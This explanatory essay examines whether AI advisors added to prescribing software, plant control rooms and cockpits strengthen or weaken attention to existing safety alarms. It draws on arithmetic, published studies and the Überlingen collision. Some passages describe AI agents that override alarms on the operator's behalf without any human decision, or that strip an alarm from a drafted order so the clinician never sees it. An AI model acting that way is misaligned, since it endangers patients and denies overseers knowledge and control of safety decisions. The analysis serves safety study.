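# How AI advisors affect attention to existing safety alarms

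## Alarms, and the AI advisors now placed beside them

A safety alarm is an automatic signal, triggered by a rule or a threshold, that a person may need to act. Hospitals (where staff usually say "alert"), refineries, power stations and aircraft have relied on alarms for decades, and the people who receive them don't act on a great many of them. Companies and research groups are now adding AI advisors to these workplaces. These are assistants built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, that assess the situation and give advice in words to the person in charge. Most of the old alarms remain, but they now share the screen with advice that is fluent and seems well informed.

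Suppose a doctor is treating a urinary infection in a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which strengthens warfarin's effect and can lead to serious bleeding, so the prescribing software raises an alarm. On the same screen, an AI advisor is partway through a treatment plan that covers how many days to give antibiotics, what to do if the bacteria are resistant, and when to see the patient again. The doctor can switch to another antibiotic, keep this one and arrange extra blood tests, or click past the warning and go back to reading the plan.

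### How a rule becomes an alarm

The prescribing alarm goes off when the doctor orders a drug that the software's table lists as interacting with one on the patient's medication list. A simple version uses no other information, such as the dose or whether a clinic is already checking the patient's clotting every few days.

Industrial alarms more often monitor a measurement. *OperAItor* (2026), a design for running a chemical process with language-model agents, describes the usual logic. A high alarm comes on when the measured value reaches a limit L and clears only when the value falls below L − h, where h is a small margin. With a limit of 10 bar and a margin of 0.5 bar, the alarm starts at 10 bar and lasts until the pressure drops below 9.5 bar. Without the margin, a pressure hovering around 10 bar would switch the alarm on and off repeatedly. The limit is set below the point where automatic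 protection takes over, so a worsening fault first triggers the alarm, then an interlock (a device that forces or blocks an action regardless of what the operator wants), and finally a plant stop. Acknowledging the alarm does not change the pressure or the interlock.

A prescribing alarm usually has less backup. If the doctor clicks past the warfarin warning, the next safeguard is a pharmacist, who sees similar warnings all day.

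A warning's effect depends heavily on how it appears. A passive alarm sits on the screen, such as a yellow line under the order, and the doctor can ignore it. An interruptive alarm stops the work until the doctor responds, typically by clicking a button or choosing a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order, or lets it through only with someone else's approval. AI advisors can use these forms too, as the AI Consult system does in Kenyan clinics.

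Overriding an alarm means continuing with an action unchanged after the alarm has warned against it. An override can be the right decision. For example, a doctor might keep the antibiotic because the patient is allergic to the alternatives, and book a clotting test in three days. This counts as an override because the order didn't change, but expert reviewers might well call it an appropriate override, meaning that it was correct for this patient. A high override rate therefore doesn't show how many of the overrides were dangerous.

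Alarm fatigue occurs when people receive so many alarms, or so many irrelevant ones, that they respond less even to those that matter. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, reports that monitors on 66 intensive-care beds at an academic hospital generated more than 2 million alerts in one month. Clinicians override the vast majority of prescribing warnings, usually correctly, but the habit carries over to the few warnings of serious harm. The primer describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to ignore the alerts.

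### Why most alarms are false

It is tempting to blame this on careless doctors or poor software, but arithmetic alone goes a long way towards explaining it. Suppose that 1 order in 100 would really harm the patient if it went through unchanged. Suppose also that the alarm has a sensitivity of 95%, so it sounds for 95 of every 100 harmful orders, and a specificity of 90%, so it stays quiet for 90 of every 100 harmless ones. Both figures sound respectable. Now run 10,000 orders through it:

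| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless orders | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Of 1,085 alarms, 95 point to a real problem, or about 9%. This share is the alarm's positive predictive value. For a hazard with frequency p, the general formula is

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

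A doctor who overrides every one of these alarms without reading it will be right about ten times out of eleven, so experience reinforces the habit. But the habit also lets through 95 harmful orders that the software had caught.

Raising the alarm's sensitivity to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 8.8% to 9.2%, because the 990 false alarms remain. Raising its specificity to 99% helps far more, cutting false alarms to 99 and making nearly half of all alarms real. Restricting the alarm to patients at higher risk also helps. If 10% of the orders it checks are harmful, slightly more than half its alarms are real, even at the original 90% specificity. PSNet suggests, for example, using kidney test results in the alarm system so that warnings about drugs that damage the kidneys appear only for patients at high risk.

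Industrial machinery has the same problem. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the systems that monitor bearings and other rotating parts in process plants. Analysts set a rule for each component, such as a limit on a vibration measure. These systems catch most faults, but less than 20% of their alarms are informative, and sorting through the rest leaves analysts less time to find causes.

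### Where the advisor stands

An AI advisor can work alongside an alarm, summarise alarms for the person, filter them, or receive them in the person's place. The arrangement determines whether the person or the advisor sees an alarm first. Products mix these arrangements, and vendors' descriptions do not always make clear which one a customer is buying.

**Beside the alarm.** In the current prescribing case, the advisor has no part in raising or displaying the warfarin alarm, so the doctor sees the alarm first, when the rule fires and in the rule's original wording. The warning is still there, but the doctor may not pay attention to it, or may give its terse text less weight when a well-written paragraph next to it recommends the drug.

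Something close to this reached clinics on August 3, 2026, when four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using Ergo Visit, a redesigned office visit from the health-records company Epic. Its AI assistant, Art, listens to the conversation, displays facts from the patient's chart without being asked, and drafts the note. Clinicians can also question Art during the visit, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). OpenAI has instead connected patient records to its chatbot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reported in September that clinicians can now consult records without leaving ChatGPT for Healthcare. A clinician who works that way may see the advisor but not the prescribing screen, where any passive alarm would appear.

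Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes the same arrangement as a layer alongside the control system, outside the loop that runs the plant. But in a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, the advisor comes before the alarm. An AI assistant there monitors a delayed coking unit, which breaks down heavy oil residue. Honeywell (2025), which makes the assistant, reports in preliminary results that it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. The company doesn't report how many forecasts were false, so the assistant's positive predictive value is unknown.

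Good early advice of this kind also lowers the share of alarms that are real. If an advisor steers doctors away from half of the harmful orders in the 10,000-order example before the alarm checks them, harmful orders fall from 100 to 50. False alarms stay at about 990, so the share that are real drops from 9% to under 5%. Fewer patients are harmed, but the alarm becomes even easier to dismiss.

In aviation, *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that connects a language model to a simulated Airbus A320. The program monitors in the background until it detects a master warning or master caution, the general alarms that direct a crew to its displays. It then sends the model the flight data, every message from the Airbus system that reports failures, nearby runways and weather, and the ten most relevant passages from the aircraft's documents. The model's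 advice appears in a window over the cockpit view. In one test scenario, two hydraulic pumps fail on final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the advisor recommends landing anyway because more systems are likely to fail the longer the aircraft stays in the air.

The pilot still gets the alarm first here, but the AI's advice follows within moments and competes for the pilot's attention. Three professional pilots flew the scenarios. Those who followed the advice resolved the situation faster. Schlichting and colleagues rightly do not treat this as proof of success, and a sample of three would be too small to prove it anyway. The researchers did not report how closely the pilots read the aircraft's own failure messages once the advice was on the screen.

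**Summarising the alarms.** When something goes wrong at a plant, alarms can arrive faster than anyone can read them, which engineers call an alarm flood. In July 2026 Emerson (2026) announced a set of AI agents for power and water plants, including one that handles these floods. According to Emerson's *Ovation Alarm Insight Agent* (2026), this agent explains why an alarm matters, condenses a flood into a ranked summary that highlights the root causes, and picks out nuisance alarms for engineers to review later. It works inside the existing alarm display, and the company stresses that operators remain in control.

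The original alarms may still be available, but during a flood of them the operator reads the software's summary first. If the summary leaves out an alarm or ranks it low, the operator would have to search for it when they are busiest. A complete summary can also mislead by naming the wrong root cause and sending the operator to the wrong part of the plant. In the prescribing case, the equivalent is an advisor that shortens the warfarin warning to "one known interaction, monitor as usual", which doesn't tell the doctor about the risk of bleeding.

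**Filtering the alarms.** A filter determines which alarms reach the person. In cloud computing, *AlertGuardian* (2026) combines a filter with a summary. One stage removes noise, then a language model explains the remaining alerts and lists at most five, even when a dozen or more critical ones remain.

The arithmetic above shows why a filter is attractive. Suppose it removes 90% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real ones. The doctor now faces about 190 alarms instead of 1,085, and nearly half of them are real. But the number of harmful orders that pass without a warning rises from 5 to about 10, and the doctor can't tell an order whose alarm was removed by mistake from one that never raised an alarm.

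To filter drug-interaction alarms well, an advisor has to judge the patient, since the rule already covers the drugs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model system on the records of 277 patients, sampled from more than 2 million adults in north-west England to cover a wide range of complexity and risk. The system's failures came more often from poor reasoning about context than from gaps in drug knowledge: it was overconfident where the record was uncertain, applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient, or misunderstood how care works in practice. Models have improved since, but a filter would have to make this kind of judgement thousands of times a day with nobody watching.

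**Receiving the alarm in the person's place.** Here the alarm goes to an AI agent, which decides how to respond. In *OperAItor*, alarms go to either a human operator or language-model agents. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) describes a system in which a program writes a report on the state of the plant, a model reads it and proposes an action, and a separate program checks the proposal. During an alarm flood the report would grow too long, so it is shortened according to a fixed order of priority. A low-priority alarm, which is sometimes the first sign of a serious fault, can therefore be dropped before the AI or a person sees it.

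The model's instructions also tell it not to shut the plant down over a disturbance that it predicts will peak below the limit. This is sensible, since needless shutdowns have their own dangers. But it also means that an AI can now respond to a warning by running a simulation and keeping the plant running, which is a kind of override that no human has decided on.

In June 2026, Honeywell announced a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations (Honeywell, 2026). The company expects that operators will take on wider responsibilities as a result, and that less experienced people will be able to run plants with the knowledge of veterans. But if the agents deal with most abnormal events, these people will see fewer alarms and have less practice responding to them.

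Medicine arrives at this arrangement less visibly, when an AI assistant prepares the order. At Ochsner, a physician assistant examined a patient recovering from open-heart surgery while Art, the AI assistant, drafted orders for the ointments and medications they had discussed. Epic's account of the visit doesn't mention interaction alarms. Who sees such an alarm depends on when the software runs its check. If it checks as the clinician signs, the clinician sees the alarm, but on an order that the AI wrote and that already looks finished. If it checks during drafting, the alarm goes to the AI, which might change the drug or might treat the interaction as tolerable and hand over a draft that shows no sign of the alarm. In the warfarin case, the doctor would then sign the order without learning that there had been an alarm.

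### The question and two answers

An AI advisor could make a doctor more or less likely to notice the warfarin alarm and act on it when it matters. Some people think the advisor adds protection. It can read the whole record, explain in a sentence why these two drugs are dangerous together for this patient, and bring up hazards that no table lists, so a doctor who has learned to dismiss alarms gets a warning worth reading. Others think the alarm should stay independent, with sensing, logic and display that do not pass through the advisor. They argue that a persuasive advisor draws attention away from the alarm, and that a doctor may take the advisor's silence about an interaction to mean there is none. Few people on either side would defend prescribing alarms as they are now. The two sides disagree about what people do when an alarm and an advisor both call for attention in the same few seconds,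 and about how often the advisor would mention the bleeding risk without being asked.

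## The case that an AI advisor adds protection

The argument for adding an AI advisor starts from the fact that people are unreliable too. Doctors and plant operators get tired, focus on one task and overlook another, and get used to small deviations that haven't yet hurt anyone. A second checker that overlooks different things will catch some of these lapses, even if it makes many mistakes itself. It may also make a terse alarm more useful by explaining it.

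### A second checker that misses different things

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for a second checker in safety engineering terms. It responds to the paper on LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models spot hazards in scientific laboratories. That paper concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy in laboratories, because none passed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this follows only if the AI is the sole safeguard. In a real laboratory, a researcher is also looking for hazards, and a hazard gets through only when both miss it.

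Safety engineers picture layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In Radpour's view, a language model's holes are in different places from a person's. The model doesn't tire on a night shift, get tunnel vision in an emergency, or learn to ignore deviations after months of routine.

Suppose the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether the other missed it too, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. Radpour works through three cases on this assumption:

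| Case | Person misses | AI misses | Both miss | Gain over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested person, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 12 points |
| Rested person, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 14 points |
| Tired person on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35 points |

The night shift is the most persuasive example because an AI advisor helps an exhausted researcher more than a rested one. An AI that would fail the 70% test on a bad day adds 14 points when paired with a rested researcher and 35 when paired with an exhausted one.

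Radpour adds that a hazard missed by an AI can be catastrophic, whereas a false warning wastes a little time and, even if clumsy, may make the researcher pause and look again. This understates the harm of false warnings, which can cause alarm fatigue whether they come from an AI or a simple rule.

Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts, and considers uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous case, because human and AI errors then coincide. But Radpour expects that if the AI only advises, its errors will remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses.

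### How far the errors overlap

Let p be the share of hazards that the person misses and q the share that the AI misses. Score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The correlation r between the two sets of scores is their covariance, P(both miss) − pq, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)). Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the square root is about 0.183. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 5.5 percentage points, raising Radpour's 6% to about 11.5%.

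The person's misses and the AI's are likely to be somewhat correlated, because some hazards are hard for anyone to spot and the two often work from the same information. If another hospital prescribed warfarin and it was never added to the medication list, the doctor, the advisor and the alarm will all miss its interaction with a new drug.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people and AI models are wrong on the same items in tasks that arise in overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a factual answer is correct. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and compared the most common answer of three people on each item with the answers of models from Anthropic and Google. The people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model 65.3%. Both were wrong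 on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41.

The next table applies these correlations to Radpour's three cases.

| Person misses | AI misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.3 | Both miss, r = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 16.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 6.0% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 15.0% | 21.9% | 24.4% |

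At a correlation of 0.41, a weak AI beside a rested person lowers the miss rate by 4 points instead of 12. Even so, the AI lowers the miss rate in every row and halves it on the night shift. Shi and colleagues also found that the two AI models' errors correlated at 0.60, so a person and a model made up for each other's errors better than two models did. Their raters were paid online workers, so 0.41 is only a rough guide to what would happen with doctors and prescriptions.

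Overlap does further damage if the person doesn't realise it is there. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats the AI's evidence as separate from their own when the two partly coincide. Each source has a precision, the inverse of its error variance: τ₀ for what the person believed beforehand, τ_H for their own evidence and τ_A for the AI's. Writing T for the sum of the three, the person expects an average squared error of 1/T. The true figure is

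1/T + 2λτ_A/T²,

where λ is zero if the evidence doesn't overlap and grows as it does. The second term arises because the AI adds less than it seems to and because the person counts the shared part twice. A doctor and an advisor who read the same incomplete medication list may well agree that the antibiotic is safe. The doctor then feels surer, on no more evidence than before.

### What happens if the person relaxes

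So far we have assumed that the person looks as hard with the advisor as they did alone. Suppose instead that they lean on it, and their own miss rate rises from 20% to p′. If the AI misses 30% of hazards and its errors are independent of the person's, the pair misses 0.3 × p′. The advisor does harm overall only if this exceeds the original 20%, which requires p′ to be above about 67%.

This wide margin is perhaps the best argument that an AI advisor adds protection, but correlation narrows it. At r = 0.3, the gain disappears once the person misses about 44% of hazards, and at r = 0.41, once they miss about 37%.

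A lower overall miss rate can also leave some people worse off. For a hazard that the AI cannot detect, q is 1 and the pair's miss rate is p′, so any relaxation by the person raises it. Suppose an AI catches every hazard of the kinds it knows, which make up 70% of the total, and none of the rest. If the person goes from missing 20% of hazards to missing 40%, the overall miss rate still falls from 20% to 12%, but the rate for hazards the AI doesn't know doubles from 20% to 40%. If the warfarin interaction is one of those, the alarm may be the only warning.

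James Bono of Microsoft measured a slip of this kind in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). He randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to groups that sorted emails employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdict of Microsoft's own AI agent on each email, with a short reason, while a control group worked without AI. The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some errors, each with a plausible justification. He also told the analysts roughly how often the agent was right.

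Analysts in the control group missed 17% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while analysts who saw the clearance missed 46%. On malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged, the assisted analysts confirmed 88% and the control group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the agent catches 80% of threats, these results imply that analysts would find about 81% of threats with it and about 82% without it, because the extra misses on wrongly cleared emails offset any gain on flagged ones.

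With the agent's help, analysts recognised 86% of the harmless emails it had correctly cleared, against 65% in the control group, which means less work wasted on false alarms. Bono concludes that analysts might as well not review the emails the agent clears, since they mostly agree with it. That may be efficient, but no analyst would then check the threats that the agent missed.

Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they let a model suggest answers. On items that Anthropic's model got wrong by itself, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, and people choosing from a list of the model's suggestions were right 20.6% of the time. On items that the model got right, assisted people scored 7.3 points higher than unaided people. The comparison between conditions was not randomised, but it suggests that r is not a fixed property of the person and the AI. Showing people the AI's answer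 before they have formed their own can raise it. Neither experiment tested whether people also become less attentive to a separate alarm.

### Pharmacists with an AI co-pilot

*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test in prescribing, carried out in Singapore. The team wrote 40 complex fictional patient cases across 16 specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors adapted from real hospital reports. Senior pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm. Six pharmacists from two hospitals then reviewed cases with and without the written output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The order of the two conditions was random, the rounds were at least a day apart, and each round used new cases. Reviewers got credit for an error only if they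 identified the problem and proposed an acceptable remedy.

Pharmacists working alone caught 46% of the errors, the model alone caught 51%, and the two together caught 61%. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52% and the two together caught 66%, about one and a half times the pharmacists' unaided rate. With so few pharmacists, the overall difference between the three arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

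If their errors were independent, a pharmacist who misses 54% and a model that misses 49% would both miss about 26%, so together they would catch almost 74%. The pair achieved a little over half of that possible gain. A correlation of about 0.5 between their errors would explain the shortfall, but so would pharmacists rejecting correct suggestions, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

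The co-pilot made things worse in one category, inappropriate dosing regimens, where pharmacists caught 52% of errors alone and 43% with the model. Ong and colleagues point out that the model was trained on general text, while dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals. The drop is a problem for the redundancy argument, in which a second checker may not help but never makes results worse. It also occurred in an area where simple rules can help, since software can compare a dose with a fixed limit.

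Ong and colleagues presented the model as an alternative to rule-based alerts and left them out of the experiment. They explained that alert systems vary too much between hospitals, and that automation bias and the pharmacists' familiarity with the tools could have made the results harder to interpret. The study therefore supports adding an AI to a pharmacist's review, but it can't show how a pharmacist would respond to an alarm and an advisor on the same screen.

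The model is also old by now. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports that leading models outperformed pharmacists across a range of prescription-review tasks, most clearly in recognising errors and in complex multiple-choice questions. A better model would lower the pair's miss rate considerably. If the AI misses only 10% of hazards and the person 20%, the pair misses 2% with independent errors and 5.6% at a correlation of 0.3. But a person who then stopped looking altogether would still do better on average than they did alone, because only the 10% of hazards that the AI missed would get through. Experience would therefore give them little reason to keep looking.

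### What happened in working clinics

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from AI Consult, the advisor in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics. It checks the record at key points in a visit and returns green, yellow or red, with a reason and a suggested action. Clinicians can ignore a yellow result but must acknowledge a red one before continuing. Penda's software already had simple decision rules. Together with other quality work, these rules had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But they covered only some common conditions, and Penda wanted a tool that could check everything else.

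*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Over the study, the share of visits in which those clinicians' first entries drew a red result from the tool fell from 45% to 35%. If that reflects learning, the clinicians were missing less on their own rather than becoming less careful. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and staff from both co-wrote the paper.

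A randomised trial in the same network had less encouraging results for patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians. Reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the AI group, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. The difference was not significant after adjustment. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

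The trial also shows how people treat an advisor's own alarms. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified 72% of the time.

These figures can be applied loosely to Radpour's middle case, where the person misses 20 of every 100 hazards and the AI catches 14 of those 20. If the person acts on 19.5% of those catches, the miss rate falls only from 20% to about 17%. If partial compliance is enough to avert the harm, it falls to about 9%. How often people follow good advice therefore matters about as much as how much their errors overlap with the AI's, but Radpour's table doesn't include compliance.

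Bad advice can also do harm. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published in March 2026, covers 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language-model advisor in 2024. Clinicians changed nothing after the advice in 62% of visits. Physicians reviewing the records found 118 visits in which an existing risk was completely gone by the final notes, and 115 in which the advisor had recommended something actively harmful. The final notes included 67 of those harmful recommendations.

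### Explaining a terse alarm

An AI advisor could improve the wording of an alarm's warnings and leave detection to the alarm. Most of the experimental evidence on this comes from warnings about phishing, in which criminals send emails or build websites that imitate a trusted organisation. Like prescribing alarms, these warnings are brief, and people often click past them.

Even before language models wrote warnings, making them longer added little protection. In the large workplace experiment described in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), employees who got no warnings clicked on simulated phishing emails 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for those who got short warnings and 1,289 times for those who got detailed ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from having a warning at all, and the added detail reduced clicks only slightly further.

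A language model can fit the explanation to the case, which may help more than making the explanation longer. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (2025), an experiment with 489 people, found that advice about the specific email worked better than generic advice, although inaccurate advice could make people worse at detecting phishing. In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh showed 150 people four phishing sites. Half saw a browser's standard warning, and half saw one in which a language model pointed out the suspicious features on a screenshot. Everyone then judged eight new sites with no warnings. The group that had seen explanations got 6.44 right on average, compared with 5.16 for the others. The explanations helped people who knew least about security the most and barely helped experts.

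This is evidence that people learn from the advisor's explanations, which makes them better checkers. The conditions favoured learning, since Saha Roy and colleagues asked participants why each site was suspicious and chose test sites with similar clues. Their main results concern later judgements and don't show whether people obeyed the warnings.

For *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (2025), Cau, Desolda and colleagues told 750 people that they were trying out an email program, then counted how many clicked through its phishing warnings. Explanations by language models worked about as well as those by human experts, with no significant difference. People rated the text from one model, Llama 3.3, as easier to understand than the experts' text. Yet its feature-by-feature explanations had the highest click-through rate on real phishing emails, 14.6%, against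 7.5% for the same kind of explanation from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That gap was not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to judge an explanation by how clear people say it is. Every warning in the experiment included an explanation, so the results don't measure how much explanations help compared with a bare warning.

None of these experiments showed clinicians the same drug alarm with and without a language model's explanation. The closest medical result is for MedGuard, which uses an older kind of machine learning to flag prescriptions that don't fit the recorded diagnosis. According to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, it raised alerts with recommendations on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of the alerts. In studies of rule-based systems, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. The MedGuard study had no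 control group, and its alerts were rare as well as specific, so doctors may have accepted them because they had fewer irrelevant alerts to read.

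## The case for keeping alarms independent of the AI advisor

People who want alarms kept independent doubt the redundancy argument's assumption that an alarm works as well next to an advisor as it did alone. The doctor has seen the warfarin alarm's standard text hundreds of times, so will often pay attention to the advisor's paragraph about this particular patient instead. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, warn that too much AI output could obscure the details that matter.

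The advisor can also weaken the alarm by not mentioning the hazard. In the 10,000-order example, 95 of the 1,085 alarms were real, or about 9%. Suppose the advisor mentions 70% of real interactions and wrongly objects to 5% of harmless orders, whether or not the alarm sounds. It then says nothing about roughly 969 of the alarms, of which 28 or 29 are real, or about 3%. If the advisor checked for interactions, the doctor is right to find its silence reassuring. But the screen looks the same if the doctor asked only for a treatment plan and the advisor never checked, in which case the alarm still has about a 9% chance of being real.

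An alarm that reaches the doctor only through the advisor also fails whenever the advisor fails. If the two warn the doctor separately and their errors are independent, an alarm that misses 5% of harmful orders and an advisor that misses 30% together leave only 1.5% unflagged. If the alarm has to pass through the advisor, a failure of either one leaves the order unflagged. Even an advisor that passes on 95% of real alarms would leave almost 10% of harmful orders unflagged, about twice as many as the alarm alone. If the advisor's server went down, the doctor would get no alarms and might assume there was nothing to flag.

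### What has to be separate

Process-safety engineers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, treats a plant as having several layers of protection. Engineers estimate how often each layer fails when needed and multiply the estimates. This is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that whatever disables one leaves the others working.

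Take a vessel whose pressure control fails once in ten years. An alarm then prompts the operator to act, and engineers commonly assume that this fails one time in ten. Behind it is an automatic trip, which has its own sensor and cuts off the feed without waiting for anyone. Say that it fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

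or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the alarm and the pressure control read the same sensor, and that the trouble starts when this sensor sticks at a normal value. The control system keeps feeding the vessel, and the alarm stays quiet for the same reason. For this fault, engineers give the alarm no credit, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. The alarm would still be useful if a valve jammed, but it can't protect against the failure of its own sensor.

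Partial sharing does a lot of damage too. Let c be the probability that a shared component fails, and a and b the probabilities that the separate parts of two layers fail. Then

P(both layers fail) = c + (1 − c)ab.

Two independent safety layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. If half of each layer's failures come from a shared component, they fail together 5.3% of the time. Adding the second layer then cuts failures by about half instead of 90%, even though each layer still fails 10% of the time when tested alone.

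An alarm counts as a separate layer only if its sensor, logic, display or horn, power and network connections all keep working when the other layer fails. An AI advisor could break this separation at any of these points. If the advisor filters alarms, it becomes part of their logic, and if its chat window replaces the prescribing screen, it takes over their display. The advisor and the alarm often share sensing already, since both may read the same medication list.

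The operator is also a shared component. ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms in process plants, reserves the word "alarm" for signals that require a timely response from an operator. An alarm therefore protects people only once an operator acts, and two alarms that depend on the same overloaded operator protect less than two independent layers would. This is partly why the plant has an automatic trip. Prescribing usually has no equivalent, so the warfarin alarm and the AI advisor both depend on one doctor, even if their software is completely separate.

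### What nine agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published advice on using AI in the systems that run power stations, water works and other physical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* lists two risks related to alarms. Operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. The AI's own alarm errors can also distract operators, add to their mental load and lead to further mistakes. The agencies describe both as known risks but give no measurements of how often either occurs.

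CISA and its partner agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can invent plausible false information. They describe these models as typically working in a company's business network, on data exported from the plant, and they accept AI recommendations that support an operator's decisions. Emerson's summaries of alarm floods could fit this description if operators still make the decisions. Honeywell's agents in Ruwais fit less easily because they act on the operator's behalf. The agencies ask plants to "limit", but not to rule out, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

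Where AI does change how equipment runs, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Any process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Plants should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch back, and plan how to bypass an AI that fails.

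The agencies also want operators trained to check the AI against other sources, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This works only if those readings reach operators without passing through the AI, so the advice assumes some independence. But the agencies never state that existing alarms must stay separate, and the whole document is voluntary. The closest they come is recommending, for cybersecurity reasons, that plants push data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in, which would let an advisor read every alarm without being able to switch any off.

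### The Überlingen collision

Aviation has a well-documented case of a trusted adviser contradicting an independent alarm. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also guiding a late arrival from a second workstation. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs what followed.

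Maintenance that night had removed the visual conflict warning that would have appeared on the controller's radar screen about two and a half minutes before the collision. The telephone system was also down, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw a conflict warning on his own radar called Zurich three times without getting through, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. Both safeguards depended on the Zurich centre's equipment, so the maintenance hampered the controller and also weakened the systems that might have caught the controller's mistake.

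The aircraft carried an alarm that did not depend on air traffic control in Zurich. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. At high altitude, it alerts the pilots to traffic about 48 seconds before that point and instructs them to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to give complementary instructions. As early as 1967, the airlines' technical specification for such systems ruled out any dependence on air traffic control.

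On board the Tupolev, the instructor was the captain. A copilot with no assigned duties sat behind the two pilots.

| Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits. |
| 43 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS warnings, starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew, following the controller, push the nose down in the same second. |
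| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 30 | The pilot flying the Tupolev pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 27 | The pilot pushes the nose down again. |
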